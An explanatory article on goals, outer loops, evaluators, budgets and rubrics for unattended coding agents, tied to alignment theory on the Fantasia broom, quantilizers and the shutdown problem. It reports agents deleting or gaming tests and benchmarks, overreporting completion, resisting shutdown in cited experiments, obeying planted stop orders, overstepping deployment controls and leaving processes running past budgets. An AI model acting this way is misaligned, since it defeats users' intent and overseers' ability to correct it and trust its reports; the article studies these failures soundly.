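# Specifying goals, loops and rubrics for autonomous AI agents: how an agent can know when a task is done and what it is worth

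## What are an agent's goal, loop and rubric?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, over many steps. A chatbot uses the same kind of model but writes one reply, then waits for the person to type again. An agent can open a file, run a command, read the resulting error and try something else, perhaps hundreds of times, before it hands anything over. Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had gathered 211 definitions of the word from Twitter users before settling on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison explains that the definition mentions a goal because the loop has a stopping condition.

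The model needs software around it, called a harness, to run commands. The model writes a request, and the harness carries it out and feeds the result back as more text. The harness also supplies the agent's memory and tools. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses for programming, and much of the practice of leaving agents unattended developed around them.

A transcript records what the agent wrote during a run, which tools it called and what they returned. It can be wrong about the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked". The database may not contain a reservation, and the passenger cares only whether it does. Such mistakes matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may base many further steps on a mistake before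 anyone reads it.

### One example: a failing test suite

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix broken login code overnight. The project has a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code and report a pass or a failure. Nine of the login tests fail.

The agent first needs a goal, a written statement of what should be true when the work is done. The part of the goal that someone or something can check is the completion condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the manual page for Claude Code's /goal command, gives an example: "all tests in `test/auth` pass", with the constraint that "no other test file is modified". If the developer types only "improve the login code", the agent can't tell when it is finished, and may stop after its first plausible edit or keep rewriting code that already worked. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer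 Addy Osmani (2026) advises putting the condition in a file before the run starts, so that the agent cannot "quietly redefine done mid-run". The constraint is there because an agent can also make a test suite pass by deleting the tests that fail, which Osmani describes as a very common failure.

The loop is the program that starts the agent's next turn, checks the result and decides whether to continue. A turn is one stretch of agent work. The loop is separate from the cycle within each turn, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) explains that the harness provides this inner cycle whether or not anyone designs it, while a person writes the outer loop. Without the outer loop, the agent might repair four of the nine tests, report its progress at 11 p.m. and wait until morning for a reply. OpenAI's *Using Goals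 in Codex* lists replies people type in this situation, including "Keep going" and "Continue until this is actually done". The outer loop sends the equivalent automatically. It also needs a limit on turns, time or money, called a budget, or an agent that cannot fix the ninth test will keep trying all night.

The evaluator does the checking. It can be the agent itself, a second model, a test program or a person. Here the test suite does most of the checking. Claude Code adds a second, smaller model, which reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the condition holds. Without a separate evaluator, the agent itself decides when to end the run, and Osmani warns that models overreport completion when asked whether they are done. He gives no figure for this tendency, but it is the main reason designers keep the worker and the checker separate.

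The last piece is the rubric, a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, by which the evaluator scores the result. All nine tests can pass even if the new code is unreadable, or if the agent only wrote special cases for the nine inputs instead of fixing the login. Without a rubric, the loop accepts the first repair that passes, whatever its quality. The developer might give half the points for repairing the underlying cause, a quarter for a change small enough to review and a quarter for clear error messages. A sample task in Anthropic's testing guide also combines tests with a rubric. The agent must close a security hole that opens when the password field is empty. Tests check that the hole is closed, and a model scores the quality of the code against a rubric.

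A rubric could also serve as the completion condition, with the loop stopping at, say, 80 points. Macedo considers this weaker than using a check that always returns the same result for the same files. Such a check can serve directly as the stopping rule, whereas a model's rubric score also depends on the model's preferences and the wording of the criteria. For some work, such as a market report, there is no test suite and a rubric is the best check available.

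### Completion and value

A completion condition is a yes-or-no test of whether the task is complete. A rubric only estimates the task value, which is how much the result is worth to the person who asked for it, and that value is a matter of degree.

Whether a task is done and what it is worth are separate questions. If the agent gets all nine login tests to pass on Tuesday night and the company replaces its login system with a purchased one on Wednesday, the task is complete but the result is worthless. Suppose instead that the agent gets eight tests to pass and traces the ninth failure to a flaw that lets any customer open any other customer's account. The loop reports failure because the condition is unmet, but the developer now has something far more valuable than a passing test suite.

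Real cases are easy to find, although most are anecdotes. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes spending an hour on a document of coding standards, then leaving an agent to bring a messy codebase into line with it. After six hours the agent reported that it was finished, and colleagues mostly liked the result. But the team never merged the work, because it conflicted with changes other people had made to the same files. Dex was not much bothered, since running the agent again was easier than resolving the conflicts. In a second, less successful experiment, Dex wrote half a page about a personal productivity app, had one agent expand it into specifications and another build from those, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The specifications turned out to be "way off base", so the app was useless.

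For the opposite case, OpenAI describes setting Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on training neural networks to offset trading risk. Codex rebuilt the pricing method and matched a reference price. It could not replay the original experiments exactly, because the paper does not supply the random seeds or the saved states of the trained networks. Under the plain goal "reproduce the paper", that is a failure. It is also a good deal of information for anyone deciding whether to trust the paper, and OpenAI's recommended goal asks for a report that separates what Codex reproduced from what it only approximated. (The example comes from a company showing off its own product, so it is better evidence of the distinction than of how often things go this well.)

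Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a test involving a flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. An airline might have scored it differently, so the evaluator has to know whose benefit to measure.

An evaluator that checks only the completion condition can't detect any of this. Osmani (2026) points out in *Practical Loop Engineering* that the evaluator behind /goal checks the transcript to see whether the agent has met the stated rules, but does not judge whether the work is good.

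Those rules are usually proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the person wants. Passing tests stand in for a login that works, and a rubric score stands in for quality. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because they find ways to raise the number without improving what it stood for. The special-cased login fix is a small example of this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. In a milder form of the problem, agents meet their criteria without trickery, but the criteria leave out things the person wants. *Software as clay on the wheel* describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser with over a million lines of code in a week. The browser worked in the sense that it met the agents' criteria, but meeting them did not make it secure, fast or fit to release.

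### How the practice developed

People wrote completion conditions for one another long before they wrote them for machines. In software, a customer and a team agree on acceptance criteria before work starts, and the team counts a feature as finished when it meets them. These criteria can be a little vague because a programmer who finds one odd can ask about it.

In reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by trial and error, the program can't ask its designers what they meant. They write a reward function, a formula that turns each outcome into a number, and training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour scores highest. An agent's goal is written in ordinary language, like acceptance criteria, but an agent working overnight has nobody to ask either. Unlike a reward, which changes the model itself during training, a failed check in an agent's loop only sends the same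 model back for another turn.

Early results suggested that working in a loop greatly improved a model's performance. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites results that the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported in March 2024. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored up to 95.1% when it worked in an agent loop, while the newer GPT-4 scored 67.0% when it answered in one go.

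The outer loop dates from July 2025, when the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. It is a single line of shell script that feeds a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit and repeats indefinitely. Each restart gives the agent an empty context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once), so progress is saved only in the files on disk. Dex thinks the real idea is starting fresh on small pieces of work, more than running forever. The original line has no test for whether the job is done, although people often describe Ralph as restarting an agent until it is, so a person has to stop the loop. Huntley used the word "overbaking" for what happens if nobody does, and Dex mentions a project that acquired support for post-quantum cryptography that way.

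In *Designing agentic loops*, published in September, Willison (2025) called designing such loops a critical new skill. He wrote that they suit problems that have clear success criteria and need a lot of tedious trial and error, and his first example is a failing test.

The companies then built a stopping condition into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained /loop, which repeats an instruction at intervals, in March 2026, and /goal in May. Codex got /goal on 30 April. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, except that it stops when Codex judges the goal complete or the budget runs out. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the opening instruction and the completion condition, so a badly worded goal can misdirect the work and also make the agent stop at the wrong time.

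Developers were already practising loop engineering before it had a name. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described his work with the words "My job is to write loops" in an interview that came out on 2 June 2026. Five days later Peter Steinberger, who wrote the open-source agent OpenClaw, told developers to stop prompting coding agents and design loops that prompt them. His post had more than eight million views by mid-July. The same day as that post, Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

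Many engineers were unimpressed. One called it "a renamed cron job", after the decades-old Unix program that runs commands on a schedule. The evidence so far does not settle the argument. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 software projects in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 of them, about 0.6%. Most of these ran automatic reviews of proposed code changes. The count is probably too low, since a loop on a developer's own computer does not appear in the public files. In practitioners' writings, they found broad agreement on what a good loop contains but no systematic evidence that loops deliver the benefits their promoters describe.

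The practice moves much of the work from the middle of the job to the start. A developer who prompts each step acts as the evaluator, the rubric and the stopping rule without writing any of it down. For example, the developer sees that a fix is clumsy, remembers that the login system will soon be removed, and says so in the next message. In the stages described by Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the developer hands off first the checking, then the decision to stop, then the decision to start, and finally the writing of the prompt. At each stage, the process loses anything the developer knew but did not write down. This is why, in Macedo's reading of the practitioners, designing the check is the hard part of a loop and matters more than wording the instruction better.

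Osmani, who had named the practice, nearly made a mistake because of it. Osmani asked an agent to find features that competitors had and one of Osmani's projects lacked, and to prepare the code changes to add them. Osmani read the agent's research, skimmed its code and nearly published the changes, but then looked more closely and saw that they would make the software considerably more complicated for users, with very little benefit.

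## Why does a goal with an obvious end not by itself make an agent stop?

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, had a standard example of an endless job long before people left coding agents running overnight. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills it, keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the scene to make the mathematical point that an agent can reach a goal exactly as written and still have a reason to continue.

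The argument concerns an idealised agent called an expected-utility maximiser, which has a utility function that gives every outcome a number. For each available plan, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

### Why the broom keeps pouring

In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk that Soares gave at Google, Mickey gives a broom almost the simplest utility function possible, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This looks harmless because no outcome scores above 1, so the broom gains nothing from adding extra water or filling a second cauldron.

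But the broom has to choose under uncertainty. If P is the probability that a plan leaves the cauldron full, the plan's expected utility is

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

so maximising expected utility means maximising the probability of a full cauldron. That probability never reaches 1. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, Yudkowsky appeals to Cromwell's rule, which forbids a reasoner to treat any claim about the world as absolutely certain. The broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory of having poured may be corrupt. Soares adds that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

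Suppose the broom looks at a full cauldron and puts P at 0.999, and each further bucket would halve the remaining doubt. Stopping is worth 0.999 and pouring another bucket is worth 0.9995, so the broom pours. The next bucket raises P to 0.99975, a gain of 0.00025. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the function subtracts nothing for water or effort. If it subtracted 0.0001 per bucket, the broom would pour three buckets after reaching 0.999 and then stop. Without that penalty, any gain is enough to justify another bucket, so the broom continues up to the maximum effort it can exert.

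A deadline doesn't fix this. In Yudkowsky's example, Mickey orders the broom to finish filling the cauldron by 1 p.m., and the broom pours as hard as it can until then. Yudkowsky uses the example to define a "task" more strictly than in everyday use, as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible while working on a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is limited in none of these ways. Filling the cauldron by a deadline is limited in space and time but not in effort, because for every plan there is a more laborious one that scores slightly higher.

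The definition also has to hold for the agent's subprocesses. Soares gives the example of a system with a modest overall goal but an open-ended subprocess, which tries to use the computer's memory as efficiently as possible.

### What the utility function leaves out

The search for certainty would do little harm if the broom lost points for flooding the workshop. Soares lists more of what Mickey cares about: −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". With the −10 included, the broom would pour that extra bucket, worth 0.0005, only if it raised the chance of a flood by less than 1 in 20,000. Mickey's actual function has no penalty for flooding, so a flooded workshop at 0.9995 scores higher than a dry one at 0.999.

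In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky points out that the omission would do no damage if the robot could only leave the cauldron empty or fill it, because Mickey's short function and his full set of wishes both rank the full cauldron higher. As the robot gains options, the two begin to rank outcomes differently. Likewise, in the login repair, "all tests pass" is a safer goal for an agent that cannot edit the tests. By forbidding changes to other test files, the developer adds back one missing term, but still has to think of the rest.

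### Telling the agent how sure is sure enough

A natural fix is to keep the utility function but change how the broom chooses a plan, replacing "make P as high as possible" with a threshold. Yudkowsky's version accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. At 0.999, the broom is already past the threshold and has no reason to fetch another bucket. He considers this a genuine task, though he hedges with "we think".

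If the broom accepts any plan with more than a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, flooding the workshop also qualifies. This threshold rule, known as satisficing, removes the incentive to do more, but it doesn't rank one careful filling above a flood. Whether the broom floods the room depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, raised a further worry in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If a satisficer can rewrite its own code, the easiest way for it to reach its threshold may be to become a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected result is never lower than that of a satisficer with the same goal.

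In one reader's example, Sally aims for an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can get 10 by turning that down. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so her expectation at the start is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which misses her target. She can reach the target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for 10 and her expectation would be exactly 9.

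Other readers objected that a satisficer whose present plan already clears the threshold has no reason to change anything. Sally could also plan the whole game in advance and commit to refusing the 9, without rewriting herself (though she would then be acting just as a maximiser would). Another proposal was to write the ceiling into the utility function, so that nothing above 9 counts. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which is what the broom was. The post's title is therefore too strong, since most satisficers have no particular preference for becoming maximisers. But the threshold rule permits the change and sometimes recommends it. It also permits a satisficer to build a separate maximiser and leave it running.

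### Not trying too hard

Yudkowsky calls the missing property mild optimisation. A mild optimiser asked to paint one car pink paints the car and stops. It does not try to raise the probability that the car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999, or build a second system to do so. Arbital's *Mild optimization* treats mild optimisation as an open problem, and nobody has fully defined it.

The best-developed attempt is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do when asked to fill a cauldron, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top 10%, say, of the probability, and picks from those at random in proportion to their original weights. Because it keeps a tenth of the probability, no action can become more than 10 times as likely as it was. If 1 person in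 10,000 would flood the workshop, the quantilizer floods it at most 1 time in 1,000, whereas a maximiser that rated flooding the surest method would do it every time.

The same bound applies to costs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this guarantee holds if the considerations missing from the score can improve an outcome only by a limited amount, as when they can only make it worse. If they can improve it without limit, the guarantee disappears and simply imitating people is the safest choice.

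Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. The ordinary optimisers exploited their scores. One that earned points for leaning forward leaned until it fell over, and one that played pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The results are fairly modest support for quantilizers. They did better than the optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat simple imitation only in the leaning game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee held.

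Long jobs are also difficult because the factor multiplies with each choice. A factor of 10 per choice can reach a million over six choices, and a coding agent may make hundreds. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing once among whole plans would avoid the multiplication, but it requires a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

Researchers also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. MIRI argues that it will seldom hand control to a maximiser, because doing so is a bizarre action that is rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both can be right, depending on the base distribution, since a person with a bucket hardly ever builds an optimiser, while programmers routinely write scripts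 that search for the highest score.

### Charging for side effects

Another approach subtracts a penalty for impact, so that the broom scores 1 minus its impact for a full cauldron. But impact is hard to measure. Yudkowsky first considers counting the things in the agent's world model that an action disturbs. This works until the agent learns about gravity. Moving any object then disturbs every other object, so every action gets the same penalty.

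His next version penalizes the agent for how different the world ends up from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that cures a patient's cancer then has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway, since that keeps the number of deaths the same. It may also rearrange the atmosphere freely, because the weather is chaotic and every molecule would have ended up somewhere else anyway. It can also lower its penalty by hiding what it has done.

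Even a sound measure of impact would not by itself make the agent stop. An agent that maximises "full cauldron minus impact" will keep working to remove the last trace of impact, just as the broom kept working to remove the last trace of doubt that the cauldron was full. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine an impact penalty with mild optimisation and a small, clearly achievable goal.

### Why a stop button in the utility function fails

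Mickey might accept an overzealous broom if he could switch it off. Writing a stop button into the utility function means giving the broom one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that the balance between the two scores creates bad incentives. Suppose the broom expects 0.999 from carrying on. If shutting down is worth only 0.5, the broom gains by keeping Mickey away from the button. If it is worth 1, the broom gains by getting him to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to ordinary gambling, where a player can gain by giving up a little of a prize for better odds of winning the larger one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed topping up the shutdown score so that it always equals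 what the agent would have expected otherwise. The broom then has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed, but it chooses its plans as if nobody will ever press it, and will not spend any effort on keeping it connected or on building helpers that obey it. It can even have a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the top-up raises the shutdown score to match, so the agent prefers to build the arm because it now expects 10 instead of 5.

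Newer research tries to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to postpone shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either case. Thorstad objects that such an agent cuts the run short about half the time, however many coins it could have collected by continuing. Having no preference about run length removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it is not much use to someone who wants the agent to stop when the work is finished.

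### Do language-model agents behave like the broom?

A language-model agent reads an instruction and produces the next piece of text or tool call, rather than ranking every possible plan by a formula that rewards a full cauldron. Because it learned from human writing, it also has a fair idea that people who want a cauldron filled don't want a flood. Soares anticipated this objection and answered that a system can understand human wishes without having them in its objective. That is a good answer for the broom, whose objective is a separate piece of code, but a weaker one for an agent whose goal is a sentence, because the model's understanding of people determines how it interprets the sentence.

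Researchers can test whether language models have anything like a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function predicted the choices better as models got larger. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and checked whether a model chose better versions at least as often as worse ones against the same alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the order in 41.3% of cases, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. A smaller model in the same family scored 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small reversal counts as a failure, but the results don't suggest that larger models are steadily turning into maximisers.

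The broom carries on because a better expected outcome is always a reason for more effort, but such preferences may not make a model work harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a fitted utility ranking predicted 94.4% of models' held-out choices. They then gave seven models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who could not see the offers preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. The study tested single pieces of writing, not long runs with tools, but its results suggest that effort depends more on the wording of the request than on any hidden utility. If so, "do whatever it takes" is a risky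 thing to put in a goal.

One reason to take the broom seriously is where agents are heading. Yudkowsky argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will spend a lot of money on taxis. As developers train out this waste, agents should increasingly behave as if they had a utility function. The argument doesn't establish what that function contains, though, and it could include plenty of concern for keeping floors dry. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training never gives a model exactly the objective its developers wrote, and concludes that this mismatch is another gap that strong optimisation can widen.

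There is also some evidence that agents carry on when someone has told them to stop. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The large drops for GPT-5 and o3 are not what one would expect of a maximiser.

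Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test in October. They inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions, 63,000 times across seven current models, and gave the models a way to verify that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of session. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some of the models that carried on wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, even after verifying the request. These explanations sound rather like the broom's reasoning, but a habit of finishing things, learned in training, would also produce them. Current agents also often stop too early.

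Whether an agent stops also depends on the loop around the model. Claude Code's /goal command uses a threshold rule. It ends the run the first time the evaluator judges the condition met, so the agent doesn't have to keep working to get from 99.9% sure to 99.95%. A loop that has the instruction "make this program faster" and keeps every version with a better score is a maximiser, even if the model inside it is not, and it has no natural end. Both loops select for whatever someone wrote down, so the missing terms are the part of the cauldron problem that applies most directly to present-day agents.

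### What a budget repairs

A budget limits the run from outside the agent. For example, the harness can stop after 50 turns, whether or not the agent thinks the cauldron is full. This adds the limit on time and effort that Mickey's function lacked, and it works for both a maximiser and a confused chatbot, provided the agent cannot alter the harness.

That proviso is hard to meet with a very capable maximiser, because a limit keeps it from a higher score. Yudkowsky notes in *Limited AGI* that more power helps with almost any goal, so a designer would have to remove the incentive to gain it throughout the system. Soares and colleagues compare restraining such an agent to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Current agents mostly obey limits even when nothing enforces them, so a counter in a separate program is a reasonable safeguard.

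A limit is more reliable when the harness enforces it by not starting the next turn than when it only tells the agent to stop, because a model may ignore a real stop message or obey a planted one. When Biyani and colleagues sent stop requests that models could not verify, the least effective was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once. Models ignored it in 20.6% of cases on one set of tasks and 31.1% on another. Kimi K3 responded to a budget warning by hurrying, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some models also obeyed stop orders that the researchers had planted in files the agent was reading; Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 26 of 32 attempts.

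A budget does not limit how much an agent can change within a turn. An agent with permission to delete a database can do it on turn three of 50, and only narrower permissions prevent that. Reaching the limit also doesn't mean the work is finished, and the run may end with a file half rewritten. The count can also leave out processes the agent has started. In *Fantasia*, Mickey tries to destroy the broom and ends up with a crowd of brooms, all carrying water. A coding agent can similarly start a scheduled job, a background process or a second agent on a separate account, and these will keep running after the agent reaches its limit unless the harness counts them and shuts them down.

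## How do you write a goal whose completion can be checked?

A written goal can be clear enough for two people to agree on whether an agent has met it, even though it always leaves something out. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a rough test of this, based on reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line problems for measuring agents. Two experts read a task's description, and each writes a program to check the result. If the description is complete, any work that passes one program will also pass the other.

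"Improve performance" fails this test because one expert might measure how quickly pages load while the other measures how much memory the server uses. OpenAI uses the phrase as its example of a weak goal for Codex. Its replacement requires the 95th-percentile latency of an online shop's checkout to fall below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. Adding the phrases of this new goal one at a time makes it easier to see what each one does.

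| Wording of the goal | A result that would wrongly count as done |
| --- | --- |
| Improve performance | The home page loads slightly faster and checkout is as slow as before |
| Reduce checkout latency | Latency falls from 180 ms to 179 ms |
| Reduce checkout latency below 120 ms | The average is 112 ms, but one customer in ten waits 400 ms |
| Reduce 95th-percentile checkout latency below 120 ms | The agent times an empty basket on an idle machine and gets 60 ms |
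| The same, on the checkout benchmark | The benchmark reports 95 ms because the code no longer checks whether items are in stock |
| The same, with the correctness tests passing | The agent has put smaller baskets in the benchmark |

Latency is the delay between a request and its response, and the 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish. The percentile matters because an average can hide slow requests. If 90 requests take 80 ms and ten take 400 ms, the average of 112 ms looks like success, but the 95th percentile is 400 ms.

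The agent can also tell from the finished wording when to keep working. OpenAI points out that neither an improvement from 180 ms to 135 ms nor a result under 120 ms with failing tests meets the goal. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report that instead of claiming success.

The last row of the table shows that an agent can exploit even this wording. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that worked out how a benchmark exercised a program, then changed the program to suit those conditions. Swapping the benchmark's contents for equivalent ones can catch this, since a real improvement should still show up after the swap. The developer could keep a second set of baskets that the agent never sees. But tuning software for one fixed workload can also be good engineering, so the developer has to decide whether the goal is a faster checkout in general or only for the shop's usual orders.

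It also helps to run the check before the agent starts. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a set of game-development tasks, accepts a task only if at least one reference solution passes and the untouched project fails. Someone leaving an agent to work overnight rarely has a reference solution, but can run the benchmark once or twice. If it already reports 118 ms, the agent can finish without changing anything. If the result varies between 115 and 125 ms, the agent can rerun the benchmark until it passes by luck, so the goal should require, say, three passing runs in a row.

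### Anthropic's three parts and OpenAI's six

The finished latency goal contains the three things Anthropic recommends for a goal in Claude Code: one measurable end state, a stated check and any constraints that matter. OpenAI's list for Codex has three corresponding parts (outcome, verification surface and constraints) and adds boundaries, an iteration policy and a blocked stop condition.

The outcome is the end state itself. Without one, the agent can't tell when to stop, as with "improve the login code".

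OpenAI uses "verification surface" to mean the test, benchmark, report or other evidence that proves the outcome. It prevents the agent from declaring success because the work is probably done, or because a measurement it chose came out well. One of Anthropic's examples is simply "`npm test` exits 0", which means that the test command finishes without reporting an error. Claude Code's evaluator reads only the transcript, so a developer using the latency goal there should tell the agent to print the benchmark's full output. Otherwise the evaluator may see only the agent's claim that the figure is 118 ms.

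Constraints prevent the agent from reaching the outcome by breaking something else, as when it drops the stock check. Checking whether the agent kept to them also takes evidence. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined each instruction in the files of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents, and found that even instructions of the same kind differ sharply in whether anyone can verify them. An evaluator can check "change nothing outside this folder" against a list of changed files, but has very little to go on with "keep the code tidy".

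A constraint can also be checkable without ensuring the intended result. In one of OpenAI's short examples, Codex must convert a program from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of the language that checks whether code handles each kind of data consistently. The result must compile in strict mode without the explicit type `any`, which turns that checking off for a value. This rules out the most obvious shortcut, but an agent could still add comments that make the compiler ignore errors. Even a program that compiles properly may not work, so the goal also needs a test of behaviour.

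Boundaries limit which files, tools and data the agent may use, so that it doesn't do damage elsewhere. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running software systems. The agents acted on more than they should have in 60–77% of cases involving shared controls for deployment, traffic and capacity. The paper recommends naming the exact resource the agent should change, and describes this as the easiest safeguard available to users.

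OpenAI's fuller version of the latency goal has a boundary of this kind: "Use only the checkout service, benchmark fixtures, and related tests." "Use" is risky because it could mean running the fixtures (the fixed data that a benchmark runs on) or rewriting them. An agent that cut every basket in the fixtures to a single item would arguably stay within the boundary, get under 120 ms and keep the tests passing. A safer boundary would let the agent run the fixtures and tests but edit only the checkout service.

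The iteration policy governs how the agent chooses its next attempt. In the latency goal, the agent must record what it changed, what the benchmark showed and which experiment looks best to try next. This record makes the agent less likely to retry a failed idea after the harness has condensed its earlier work, or to pile up changes without testing them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing results from 100 machine-learning papers. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

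The blocked stop condition is for an agent that can't finish. Without it, the agent can only claim success or keep going until the budget runs out. OpenAI asks for a report of what the agent tried, what evidence it gathered, what stopped it and what input would help. Requiring the agent to name an obstacle is important because agents often give up early. In the RECLAIM experiment, failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* currently advises specifying which decisions need the user's input and letting the model take any other authorised step itself.

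Anthropic's list is shorter partly because Claude Code handles some of this outside the goal. Permission settings restrict what the agent can access, and the evaluator's reason for rejecting a turn guides the next one. The evaluator can also end the run if it judges the condition impossible to meet. Anthropic's three parts are probably enough for fixing nine failing login tests. The other three matter more as a run gets longer and the agent has more access.

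Neither company's guidance measures how much any of these parts helps, and some evidence suggests that wording alone has a limited effect on when an agent stops. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models repairing software. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. The paper lists prompting agents to stop among the remedies that did not work, so a good completion condition still needs a loop that acts on it.

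### Goals with no yes-or-no test

No command returns "pass" when an agent has reproduced a scientific paper. OpenAI's example of such a task is reproducing *Deep Hedging* (2018), by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. *Deep Hedging* tests whether neural networks can learn to hedge, or offset trading risk, as effectively as strategies derived from a mathematical model, including when trades cost money and when there are many assets.

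The goal "Reproduce the paper" doesn't specify which results matter or how closely they must match. OpenAI recommends deciding what evidence will count as success before the work begins, because an agent that already has a result that falls just short can easily describe it as a success. The agent lists the paper's main claims, matches each to the available evidence, rebuilds what it can and labels the result.

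Codex's work on the paper shows how the labels differ:

- **Reproduced.** This fits the reference price that Codex matched under the Heston model, a model in which the size of market swings itself varies at random.
- **Approximate.** Codex trained its own networks to hedge, and their results came close to the published ones. These networks support the paper's claim, but they are not the ones the paper describes.
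- **Blocked.** This fits an exact replay of the original training. Besides the random seeds and saved networks, the paper leaves out the simulated price paths.
- **Uncertain.** This covers whatever the evidence leaves open, such as how much the missing price paths affected the published figures.

OpenAI's sample entry for the Heston hedge lists the claim, the method Codex used, the evidence, a status ("close approximate reproduction") and the remaining uncertainty. Because the status and the uncertainty are listed separately, a claim can have a fairly good status and still have an open question.

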